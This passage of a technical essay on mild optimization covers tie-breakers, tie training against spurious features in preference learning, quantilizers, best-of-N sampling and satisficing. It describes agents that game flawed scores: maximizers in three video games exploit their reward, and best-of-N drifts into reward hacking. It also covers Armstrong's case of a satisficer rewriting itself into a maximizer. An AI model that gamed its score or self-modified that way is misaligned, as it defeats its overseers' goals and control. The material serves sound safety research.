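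The hospital's agent had such a gap. It preferred lowering the heating to the same plan with a costlier contractor, but could rank neither against dimming the lights. A tie-breaker has to place dimming the lights above both heating plans, between them or below both, and the agent's preferences don't determine which. The choice of tie-breaker can therefore change which plan is chosen. On the hospital's shortlist, maximality permits dimming the lights, the cheaper heating plan and the ventilation plan. A tie-breaker that favours safety picks dimming the lights, while one that favours savings picks the ventilation plan.

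The commenter is right about one important class of rules. Suppose the tie-breaker ranks all the options in one fixed order that never contradicts the agent's preferences. The agent then always takes the highest-ranked option available, and numbering the positions in the order gives it a utility function. Ranking options by a weighted sum of expected safety and expected savings is such a rule. It also ranks gambles consistently, which makes the agent an expected utility maximizer.

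A fixed order that ignores the agent's preferences can produce a different result. For example, a program might store the costlier heating plan first, the lights second and the cheaper heating plan third, and take the first permissible plan it reaches.

- Offered the two heating plans, it takes the cheaper one, because the costlier one is not permissible.
- Offered the costlier heating plan and the lights, it takes the heating.
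- Offered the lights and the cheaper heating plan, it takes the lights.

These choices run in a circle, so no utility function can represent them.

Slack can make an agent's choices circular even with a sensible tie-breaker. Take three plans with safety scores of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, where the less safe plans save more. With a slack of 0.02 and the highest savings as the tie-breaker, the agent chooses the 0.95 plan over the 0.97 plan, the 0.97 plan over the 0.99 plan, and the 0.99 plan over the 0.95 plan. This agent is not an expected utility maximizer, but that offers little reassurance, because it is open to a money pump and still takes the highest savings in every permissible set.

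The objection fails if the selector chooses at random each time, because it will then pick different options from the same pair. But a program that shuffles the list once and keeps that order does have a fixed ranking. The objection can also fail when the selector is outside the agent. For example, a nurse who chooses a plan based on which wards are full that day follows no fixed ranking. But if an external selector always picks the cheapest plan, the agent and selector together are still a maximizer.

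Maximizing a utility function is also not dangerous in itself. A program that always picks the first plan in alphabetical order maximizes a utility function that ranks plans by name. As long as the names are unrelated to harm, the program is no more likely to give the hospital a harmful plan than if it picked at random.

### Tie-breakers nobody intended

The commenter suggested that designers might avoid the problem by never giving the agent a tie-breaker. That is possible for a system that only proposes actions, since it can return the whole set. But a system that acts has to choose one action, and *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves that it sometimes cannot do so even-handedly.

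Suppose two options are so alike that swapping their labels leaves all the available information unchanged. An even-handed rule must then give the same ranking after the swap. But if it ranked one option above the other, the swap would reverse that ranking, so the rule must either leave the tie unbroken or use something arbitrary from outside that information. Chess tournaments apply a series of tie-breaks based on the games, and if players are still tied, they flip a coin or use alphabetical order.

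Feys also proves that every reasonable strict rule consists of a part that the information determines and an arbitrary part that completes it. The hospital's hundred plans differ in many ways, so more information could give a reason to prefer one. But if a program checks only whether a plan meets the target, that check can't rank them, and something else in the software will determine which plan is chosen.

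Often the tie-breaking rule is the order of the search. If a program stops at the first plan that meets the target, the order in which it examines plans determines which one it returns. Functions that find a maximum also commonly return the first of several tied items. If the finance department sorts the database by predicted bill for its own convenience, the first acceptable plan is now the cheapest one, and the hospital gets the ventilation plan without any change to the agent.

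A limit on computing time can have a similar effect. The planner chooses among the plans it managed to evaluate, which favours plans that are easy to simulate. Simulating the shutdown of one large fan may take a single calculation, while simulating adjustments to forty thermostats takes many. If big, simple changes also tend to be more dangerous, the time limit makes harm more likely.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on problems such as assigning houses to people, without telling them what should count as a good solution. With some exceptions in small problems, the models defaulted to the standard algorithm for each kind of problem, though they often made mistakes carrying it out.

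Such a default can lead to worse outcomes when there are ties. In top trading cycles, the standard algorithm for trading houses, each person points to a favourite house, and the algorithm carries out the trades that form a circle. Suppose one owner likes her own house and another equally and points to her own, while the other house's owner prefers hers to his. Both keep their houses, although a swap would make him better off and her no worse off. With strict preferences, the algorithm never misses such an improvement. In the tests with ties, models that applied it correctly still produced solutions that could be improved in this way.

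### Tie-breakers learned in training

A model can also learn a tie-breaker that appears nowhere in its code. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses in which a judge has marked one as better. In the most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. The original method has no label for a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses. A model trained this way gets no examples of how to treat two equally good responses, so it has to extrapolate from pairs in which one was clearly better.

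A reward model trained on preferences may learn features that have little to do with quality. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* lists long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery among the features that such models rely on because they correlate with judges' choices. When two answers are equally accurate, a model that has learned even a slight bias towards length will rank the longer one higher, as the u + εv agent would with length as v.

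*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger, Thornley and colleagues, ICML 2026) explains how the extra weight arises. The paper divides the features of a response into causal ones, which determine its true quality, and spurious ones, which only correlate with quality in the training data.

Take one causal feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length, each scaled so that the average squared difference between two responses is 1. Let c be the winner's average lead in accuracy, s its average lead in length, and r the average product of the two differences. If the model's score differences stay small, training gives length a weight proportional to

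- (s − r × c) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.8, c = 0.5 and s = 0.45, the weight on length is 0.14 and the weight on accuracy is 0.39. By the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if winners tend to have more of the spurious feature, or if the spurious feature correlates with the causal one. Collecting more data from the same source does not help, because c, s and r are properties of the source.

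The weight is generically nonzero, but it is zero when s equals r × c. This happens when the judges respond only to accuracy and the difference in length is, on average, proportional to the difference in accuracy. So correlation alone doesn't always produce a spurious weight. It also takes something such as judges who slightly reward length for its own sake or a nonlinear relationship between length and accuracy, and real data probably contain both.

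### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding the missing examples through a method called tie training. It uses pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. Developers label the winner of each pair at random, or include the pair twice with opposite labels, and then train as usual on the enlarged dataset.

This works because training penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model scores one response higher than the other by m, the penalty is log(1 + e^(−m)) when the label agrees and log(1 + e^m) when it disagrees. At m = 2 these penalties are 0.13 and 2.13, an average of 1.13. At m = 0 both are 0.69. Training on balanced labels therefore pushes m towards zero, and since the responses differ only in spurious features, this shrinks the spurious weights.

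The theory also puts a bound on the remaining weight. Say that ties make up a share t of the training pairs, and that the average squared difference in spurious features is k times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. If the variation is equal in all spurious directions, the weights shrink to at most

- (1 − t) / (1 − t + t × k)

of their former size. With 30 percent ties and k = 5, that is about a third.

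The main test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number, the building's age and the lobby's size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in the 5,000 ordinary training pairs. The researchers tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. In "informative" ties, the irrelevant details differed greatly, in a random direction, while "non-informative" ties kept them in line with quality.

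| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ties | 92.3 percent | 74.0 percent | 64.2 percent |
| 30 percent non-informative ties | 91.2 percent | 81.9 percent | 76.9 percent |
| 30 percent informative ties | 92.4 percent | 82.9 percent | 86.7 percent |

The tie-trained models saw more data, but that probably doesn't explain the improvement. Both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs, yet the informative ones did almost 10 points better when the correlation was reversed. In a separate experiment on a small neural network, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25 percent as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. With ties as a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70 percent. A modest number of ties may be enough. In further runs with the hotel model, a 10 percent share of ties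 added 11.4 points, and raising the share to 50 percent added only about 11 more.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) showed that some ties are more useful than others. A tie that the model already treats as a tie teaches it nothing, and some ties can even increase its reliance on spurious features. The paper's simplest remedy is to select the tied pairs on which an already trained model's scores differ most. In a new version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave an accuracy of 92.1 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. In another task, where the model had to prefer safe responses regardless of how many emojis they contained, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 percent. The score difference on a tied pair also directly measures an unintended tie-breaker, so developers could use it to look for one.

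The evidence comes from small models and controlled data. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adding ties to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarization, whereas the hotel model performed no worse on its original task. Nobody has yet shown which result is typical of large models trained on natural data.

Another objection, from commenters on tie training, is that someone has to know which responses are equally good. Suppose judges reward whatever looks good at a glance. Developers would need pairs of equal true quality to build proper ties, but they can get only a more careful judgment, which may share some of the quick judgment's errors. Ties based on the careful judgment would make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but would not correct the errors the two judgments share. The method's defenders accept this and present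 the method as a remedy for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, not for labels that are wrong.

Tie training also has a limited effect if it shrinks the weight on a spurious feature without removing it. Suppose the feature makes a model choose one of two equally good responses 88 percent of the time. If tie training cuts that weight to a third of its original value, the figure falls to 66 percent. But if the operator always takes the likeliest response, the model chooses the same one 100 percent of the time both before and after training, because in an exact tie any remaining weight determines the choice, just as any small ε did.

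### Picking the least harmful option

Some rule will settle the choice anyway, so designers could deliberately choose one that minimizes harm. If the tie-breaker took the plan with the lowest harm score among the hospital's hundred, its 6.6 bits of selection would go toward avoiding the ventilation plan, and the hospital would still save its 10 percent. The harm score doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If it has a correlation of 0.5 with true harm, and both are normally distributed, picking the plan with the lowest score out of 100 lowers expected harm by about 1.25 standard deviations.

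Using harm only to break ties among plans that meet the target protects less than ranking safety first would. If every such plan were harmful, the tie-breaker would return the least harmful one instead of giving up the target.

The harm score is also a proxy, and the tie-breaker strongly optimizes it. Suppose each plan's estimated safety is its true safety plus an independent error that varies as much as true safety does. The plan with the best estimate out of 100 will appear to be about 3.5 units safer than average, where one unit is the standard deviation of true safety. On average, half of that apparent advantage comes from error. The hospital still gains about 1.8 units, but it will overestimate the safety of the plan it chose.

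Larger flaws in the harm score can lead to worse choices than having no score. If the hospital estimates harm from alarms on the wards, a plan that cuts power to the air-quality monitors will look unusually safe. Suppose instead that the harm model has a 10 percent chance of failing to detect the danger of the ventilation plan. Whenever that happens, the plan gets the best score because it leaves light and heating unchanged. The tie-breaker would then pick the ventilation plan 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as an equal random draw would.

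The designers could instead use the same model only to remove plans it flags as harmful, then pick at random from the rest. The ventilation plan would pass the screening 10 percent of the time and would then be one of a hundred plans left, so the hospital would get it 0.1 percent of the time. But the random pick would ignore the finer distinctions in the harm score, so the hospital would be as likely to get a plan that annoys the whole ward as one that nobody notices.

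## What does a random draw from the set guarantee?

A uniform random draw from the hospital's hundred plans picks the ventilation plan 1 percent of the time. We can calculate this only because the example specifies which plans are harmful. The hospital's designers don't have that information, so they need a limit on the risk that holds whichever plans are harmful. A random draw gives them that limit if they know how common harmful plans are among the options they started with.

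### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution over actions that the designers consider reasonably safe, ranks the actions by expected utility, and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's 2016 workshop paper, suggests weighting each action in the base distribution by how likely a person would be to take it.

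Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. To build a quantilizer, sort the actions from best to worst and go down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. The agent takes each of these actions with probability

- Q(a) = D(a)/q

and never takes any of the others. If the cut-off falls partway through an action, that action gets only the probability that is left over. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it turns into an optimizer over the actions that the base distribution contains.

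Let c(a) be any nonnegative cost that the agent's score leaves out, such as harm to patients. Taylor's main bound takes three steps to derive.

1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every a.
2. Since c(a) is never negative, Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions shows that the expected cost under Q is at most 1/q times the expected cost under D.

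An agent that draws from the top 10 percent therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1 percent has at most 100 times. The proof assumes only that c is never negative, so it covers harms that nobody has thought of. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it, where you don't need to know whether any particular apple is good.

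### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in a specific sense. For any strategy S, let t be the largest value of S(a)/D(a), the factor by which S makes an action more likely than it is under D. An adversary who knows S and can place the hidden cost anywhere, subject only to a fixed average under D, will put all of it on the action with the largest factor. The expected cost under S is then t times that average. The limit a strategy can guarantee on expected hidden cost therefore depends only on t.

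Once a designer has chosen t, a quantilizer with q = 1/t gives the highest score available at that value. It raises the best-scoring actions to t times their base probability, working down from the top until the probabilities add up to 1.

This also explains why the agent has to randomize. Suppose the hospital added a bonus for plans that people often choose, and the agent took the plan with the highest total. It would still take the same plan every time, and if that plan has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, t is 10,000. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the possible loss has no limit when actions vary continuously, because each action then has a base probability of zero.

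Assuming an adversary is pessimistic, since nobody is deliberately hiding harm in the hospital's list. But a search for high scores can act rather like an adversary, because it tends to find the plans whose scores are most wrong.

Designers who know more about where the errors are can do better than a quantilizer. If they expect the worst plans to be at the top of the ranking, they can discard the top few and draw from those just below. In the hospital example, discarding the cheapest plan would remove the ventilation plan. In Taylor's setting, designers have no reason to do this, because the hidden cost could just as well be in the plans just below.

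### The hospital's draw is a quantilizer

Picking at random from a permissible set, with each option equally likely, is the same as using a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over all the options and whose q is the set's share of them. The hospital's set contains 100 of 10,000 plans, so q is 1 percent. Five of the 10,000 plans are harmful, so the base rate of harm is 0.05 percent. The risk of drawing a harmful plan is at most the base rate divided by q, which is 5 percent. The actual risk is 1 percent, because only one of the five harmful plans meets the target and is therefore in the set. If all five met it, the risk would equal the 5 percent bound.

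The bound depends on the size of the set, not on how the proposer built it. A set of 100 plans from maximality, or from ranked priorities with slack, would have the same 5 percent limit. But most rules for building sets don't fix the size. With slack, one badly overrated plan can end up as the whole set, and the bound then rises to 10,000 × 0.05 percent, or 500 percent, which is useless to the hospital. A quantilizer would still draw from 100 plans because it fixes q in advance.

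A fixed q also has a weakness, because it may not match the number of plans that meet the target. If only ten plans do, the top 1 percent contains 90 that don't, and the hospital usually gets one of those. If the agent scores plans only as pass or fail, a q of 0.5 percent requires it to keep 50 of the 100 plans that pass. Carey's definition lets the agent order tied plans arbitrarily. If it happened to order them by bill, it would keep the ventilation plan and double that plan's probability to 2 percent, still well below the 10 percent bound for that q.

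The bound applies to each draw separately, so over two independent draws with q = 1 percent, a pair of actions that is harmful only in combination can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely.

### The base distribution carries the safety

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution's own rate of harm, which the factor 1/q multiplies. Suppose the hospital replaces its equal odds with records of what building managers have done, and that 5 percent of the managers' plans met the target and one in 100,000 endangered a patient. If the agent draws from the successful plans in proportion to how often managers used them, q is 5 percent, so harm can become at most 20 times as likely. The risk is then at most 20 in 100,000, or 0.02 percent, whereas the equal draw has an actual risk of 1 percent.

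Equal odds can also be much worse than in the hospital example. If the 10,000 plans were random settings of every switch and thermostat in the building, perhaps 30 percent of them would endanger somebody, and a q of 30 percent or less would then guarantee nothing. Under equal odds, a plan's weight also depends on how the program divides up the options, since a plan that appears in fifty slightly different versions gets fifty times the weight.

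Human behaviour is a more sensible base, but *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. The hospital would probably train a model on the managers' records. If that model makes a harmful plan ten times as likely as the managers did, the limit on that plan's probability also rises tenfold. These errors are hard to notice because the records contain few harmful plans and may contain none.

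*Embedded Agency* also describes the choice of risk level as a knob that seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. Like a stricter savings target, a narrower draw makes the hospital more likely to get the ventilation plan. The risk is 1 percent when drawing from the top 1 percent of plans, and the plan is certain to be drawn from the top 0.01 percent. Predicted savings rise as the draw narrows, so an operator who sees only the bills would keep narrowing it.

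MIRI also says that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose half of all routine decisions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 99 units of hidden harm. On average, these decisions do slightly more good than harm. But the expected harm alone is 49.5 units, and a quantilizer may multiply that by 1/q without keeping any of the hidden good.

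### When quantilizing works

Carey turned this into a set of conditions. An action's true value is U + I, where U is the score the agent has and I is everything the score leaves out. Designers don't know I, but they assume its average under the base distribution is at least −k. In other words, people's own behaviour mostly respects even the requirements they forget to mention. The guarantee then depends on how high or low I can be for a single action.

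If I is never positive, so that no action is better than it looks, a quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least

- E[U] − k/q

where E[U] is the average score of its draws. Suppose each of the five harmful plans has a hidden cost as bad as losing 1,000 percentage points of savings. Averaged over 10,000 plans, k is 0.5 points. Suppose also that savings average 2 points over all plans, 7 over the top 10 percent and 13 over the top 1 percent.

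| q | Average savings | Largest possible hidden loss, k/q | Guaranteed value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent (imitation) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 percent | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 percent | 13 | 50 | −37 |
| 0.01 percent (optimizer) | 30 | 5,000 | −4,970 |

The best guarantee in the table comes from q = 10 percent, and it is only slightly better than imitation. The hospital's draw, with q = 1 percent, has a poor guarantee although its true average is 13 − 10 = 3 points. How much a quantilizer can gain depends on how quickly the score rises near the top of the ranking. If the score rises slowly there, imitation has the best guarantee.

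If actions can be better than they look by up to b points, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)b/q, because hidden benefits in some plans can offset larger hidden harms in others and leave the average unchanged. For example, dimmer corridors might help patients sleep. If such benefits could be worth 5 points, the guarantee at q = 10 percent would fall by 45 points to −43, while imitation would still guarantee 1.5.

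Carey shows that if hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either optimizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. Suppose no plan can be more than 3 points worse than it looks. The cheapest plan is then worth at least 30 − 3 = 27 points, and the hospital should take it.

If there is no limit on how good or bad an action can be, only exact imitation of people guarantees anything. Any other strategy takes some action more often than people do and another less often. The action it takes more often might be terrible, and the one it takes less often might be what prevents disasters, such as a routine boiler inspection that saves no electricity.

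Carey tested quantilizers on three video games with flawed scores. Human players supplied 901 recorded games of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q of the recordings, with q ranging from 50 percent down to 1 percent. Other agents either imitated all the recordings or learned to maximize the score.

The maximizing agents exploited the flaws in every game. In Mountain Car, where the score rewarded being far to the right, the agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line. The Hopper agent was supposed to walk, but it earned its points by leaning forward and fell over. In pinball, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

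The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. Carey writes in the abstract that they outperform "baselines", but imitation was one of the baselines, and they clearly beat it only in Hopper, with q = 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Pinball was the only game that met the condition for a guarantee, because trapping the ball could only make the true result worse than the score. So the theory did not predict where quantilizing would help most. Part of the reason may be that the agents had only a sample of human play (the top 1 percent of the Hopper recordings is 38 games) and copied it imperfectly.

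### Is a quantilizer an optimizer with a few bits of output?

One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a perfect optimizer limited to log₂(1/q) bits of output, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 1 percent and 20 bits for q = one in a million. Both halves of the argument hold to within a fixed number of extra bits.

- Suppose the base distribution picks strategies by writing random programs, so that a strategy with an n-bit description has a probability of about 2^(−n). The best strategy that fits in n bits then makes up about that share of the distribution. A quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) draws from the top of the same distribution, so it scores about as well.
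- Going the other way, a short program can generate a long pseudo-random list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in 2^n of them is in the top 2^(−n), so the optimizer can find one among the first few multiples of 2^n entries. It needs only about n bits to write down the position.

On this view, anyone who doubts that a narrow output channel makes an AI system safe should doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

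The argument shows that the two agents get similar scores, but a quantilizer is meant to limit harm that the score leaves out. The objection also holds for this harm when the base distribution is over random programs. A harmful strategy with an n-bit description has a base probability of about 2^(−n), and a quantilizer can multiply that by 2^n, making the strategy close to certain.

The objection mostly fails if the base distribution comes from human behaviour. "Switch off the ward ventilation" is a short instruction, but managers may follow it less than once in a billion decisions. Drawing from the top 1 percent raises that rate to at most one in 10 million. An optimizer with enough bits to write the instruction would choose it every time. The fixed number of extra bits also matters, because ten extra bits would multiply 1/q by 1,024.

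The objection is still a useful warning that a little selection can do damage. A q of one in a million corresponds to only about 20 yes-or-no choices, but a base distribution has to be very safe to withstand a millionfold increase in the probability of its rarest actions.

### Best-of-N sampling

Developers of language models routinely use something close to a quantilizer, although the reference page *Quantilization* calls it more a theoretical tool than a design people could build. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses to the same prompt, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model is the base distribution, and N corresponds to 1/q.

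The bound holds because the system can return a response only if it appears among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability in one sample. The expected value of any non-negative cost is therefore at most N times what it would be with a single sample. If the hospital drew 100 of its 10,000 plans at random and took the cheapest, it would get the ventilation plan about 1 percent of the time. With 10,000 draws (allowing repeats), the figure is 63 percent.

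Best-of-N selects slightly less hard than the matching quantilizer. If u is a response's percentile in the reward model's ranking, best-of-N returns responses with density N × u^(N−1), which reaches N only at the very top. The best of 100 samples falls outside the top 1 percent about 37 percent of the time. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a bound on how far best-of-N can move from its base distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average log of the factor by which the returned responses became more likely). The bound is

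- ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 100 this is 3.6, or 5.2 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a quantilizer with q = 1 percent.

The N-fold bound holds whichever rule picks from the samples, because a rule can only pick a response that was sampled. This makes the bound useful when the selector isn't trusted. If the hospital's proposer returned ten plans drawn at random from the permissible hundred, the ventilation plan would be on the list only 10 percent of the time. A selector that always takes the cheapest plan would choose the ventilation plan in those cases, but would choose it every time if given the full list.

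### What happens as N grows

Quality can still fall as N grows, even with an N-fold limit on hidden cost. Suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile in the reward model's ranking, except that the top 5 percent are worthless responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N then returns a response with an average true quality of N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1).

| N | Average true quality |
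| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

The reward model's score rises throughout, while true quality peaks at N = 4. This pattern is called reward hacking. (A quantilizer with q = 25 percent would average 0.68 here. It draws from the worthless top 5 percent slightly more often than the best of four does, 20 percent of the time against 18.5, but it never takes anything from the bottom three quarters.)

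Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns for true quality as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their claim that it changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of true quality is too general. Suppose responses are good between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the reward model's ranking and above the 99.9th, and bad everywhere else. The share of good results then rises from 40 percent at N = 1 to 61 percent at N = 3, falls to 5 percent at N = 50, and rises again to nearly 100 percent at N = 10,000. The claim does hold if true quality changes direction at most once along the reward model's ranking.

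An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause a decline. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every response. It still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. A small move away from the base distribution can still be harmful if the scoring error affects responses that were already common. The harm depends on where the errors are. Similarly, in the hospital example, the bound of 5 percent is higher than the true risk of 1 percent only because four harmful plans happen to miss the target.

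### Tuning how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues tested ways to stop at the peak. One is soft best-of-N, which draws N responses and then picks among them at random, with weights proportional to

- e^(λ × score)

At λ = 0 every response has the same chance, so the system behaves like the original language model. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N. The researchers also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and has only one setting to tune. Their tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the setting beyond which more selection stops improving true quality.

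In a controlled experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The researchers set the proxy score equal to true quality except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5 percent of responses, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ produced responses with about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. This is consistent with the fact that the best of 50 samples comes from the top 5 percent 92 percent of the time.

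A more realistic experiment used a dataset with 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers used an established reward model as the measure of true quality and trained much smaller reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where reward hacking appeared, tuning N or λ kept true quality at its peak. Where a small reward model always conflicted with true quality, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not using its scores.

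HedgeTune needs a sample of true quality scores to find the peak. A developer can get these from careful human ratings or from a better model that is too expensive to run every time. But the hospital lacks this information, and an agent with data only about bills can't tell when cheaper plans stop being better. Taylor's bound requires only an estimate of how much harm the base distribution does.

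Other recent methods change how the system selects or scores responses. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons of responses. They show that best-of-N is still open to reward hacking under this measure, and propose a simple variant that provably eliminates it without losing statistical efficiency. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and adjusts the weight of each. This reduced reward hacking on mathematics problems and questions about images while preserving performance. Combining models helps most when their errors differ, because a response that one model scores too highly is then less likely to be scored too highly by the rest.

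### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Reward models are most reliable on responses like those they trained on, and a larger N turns up more unusual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore lower the score of responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on responses unlike those, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then returns the response with the highest value of

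- reward − λ × prediction error

Yu and colleagues tested this on a language model with 3 billion parameters, with N from 1 to 512. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

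| Task | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The combined method still lost 1.5 points there between its peak and N = 512, although the paper describes its accuracy as improving steadily with N. On the two harder tasks, picking the most familiar response without the reward model worked better than combining the two. With the reward model alone, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell below 2 percent at N = 512, so the extra samples mostly gave it more wrong responses to select.

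In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, which suggests some of the improvement comes from favouring properly formatted answers. A network that predicted the features more accurately did slightly worse, perhaps because it also predicted unusual responses well and so no longer detected them. The choice of features mattered more. When the small network learned to predict random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9 percent.

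Like a quantilizer, this method relies on the base distribution being mostly safe, but it assesses each response separately and takes the best one. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes better use of extra samples than an earlier method that limits how far the whole distribution may move. That earlier method stopped quality from falling as N grew but seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. However, the penalty can fail when a harmful response looks ordinary. Switching off a fan is routine, so a network trained on maintenance records might not flag it as unfamiliar even when the fan is in an occupied ward.

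## Does accepting good enough results stop an agent from optimizing hard?

Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling rank the options and then limit how strongly the system favours the top of the ranking. An agent can instead set a standard and accept anything that meets it, which researchers call satisficing. This is meant to let the agent pursue its goal without going to extremes. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without covering galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

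### Two designs with the same name

One design caps utility by giving the agent 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the agent can never be completely certain that a car is pink, and it prefers a 0.9999 probability of success to 0.999. If every extra inspection halves the remaining chance of failure, ten inspections cut it to about a thousandth of what it was. An eleventh would still raise the expected utility, so the agent never has a reason to stop. It would even convert all the matter it can reach into pink cars if that made it very slightly more likely that one of them is pink.

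A penalty for side effects doesn't by itself stop an agent from optimizing hard. An agent that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will tend to exploit flaws in the impact measure, just as a tie-breaker can exploit flaws in a harm score. *Mild optimization* therefore treats low impact and mildness as separate properties and recommends both.

The other design puts the threshold on expected utility. The agent may carry out any plan with, say, at least a 95 percent chance of producing a pink car. It can now paint the car and stop, because an ordinary paint job meets the threshold. But a plan with a 99.999999 percent chance also meets it, no matter how extreme the plan is.

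The difference is visible in the hospital's 10 percent savings target when its predictions are uncertain. Suppose actual savings vary around the prediction with a normal error whose standard deviation is 5 percentage points.

| Plan | Predicted savings (percent) | Chance of saving at least 10 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dim the corridor lights | 10 | 50 percent |
| Lower the hot water temperature | 12 | 66 percent |
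| Lower the heating at night | 19 | 96 percent |
| Switch off the ward ventilation | 30 | 99.997 percent |

When the predictions were certain, all four plans tied. Now that they are uncertain, an agent with the capped utility picks the ventilation plan, because the plan that overshoots the target by the most is also the most likely to reach it. An agent with a 95 percent threshold returns the heating and ventilation plans, and if it chooses between them by coin flip, it picks the ventilation plan half the time. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because at 99 percent only the ventilation plan is left.

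A threshold on expected value also allows wild gambles. An agent that needs an expected total of at least 9 paperclips may accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, since the expected total is 10. Capping the utility at 9 paperclips rules out that gamble, but it brings back the problem of the agent that keeps checking.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximizer

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a threshold on expected utility gives little protection if the agent can modify itself. A competent maximizer does at least as well by the agent's utility function as a satisficer does, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. So if the satisficer has a plan that meets its target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer of the same utility function. This is the easier option when the original plan is complicated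 and the self-modification is simple.

The title of Armstrong's post overstates this argument, which shows that the satisficer's standard permits the rewrite, not that the satisficer prefers it. Whether the agent carries out the rewrite depends on how it breaks ties. A program that examines simple plans first and stops at the first acceptable one could well carry it out.

*Mild optimization* distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. A design is reflectively consistent if an agent with that design approves of keeping it. It is reflectively stable if the agent also rejects replacing it with a different design. Satisficing is consistent but not stable, because a satisficer will accept another satisficer as its successor but may also accept a maximizer.

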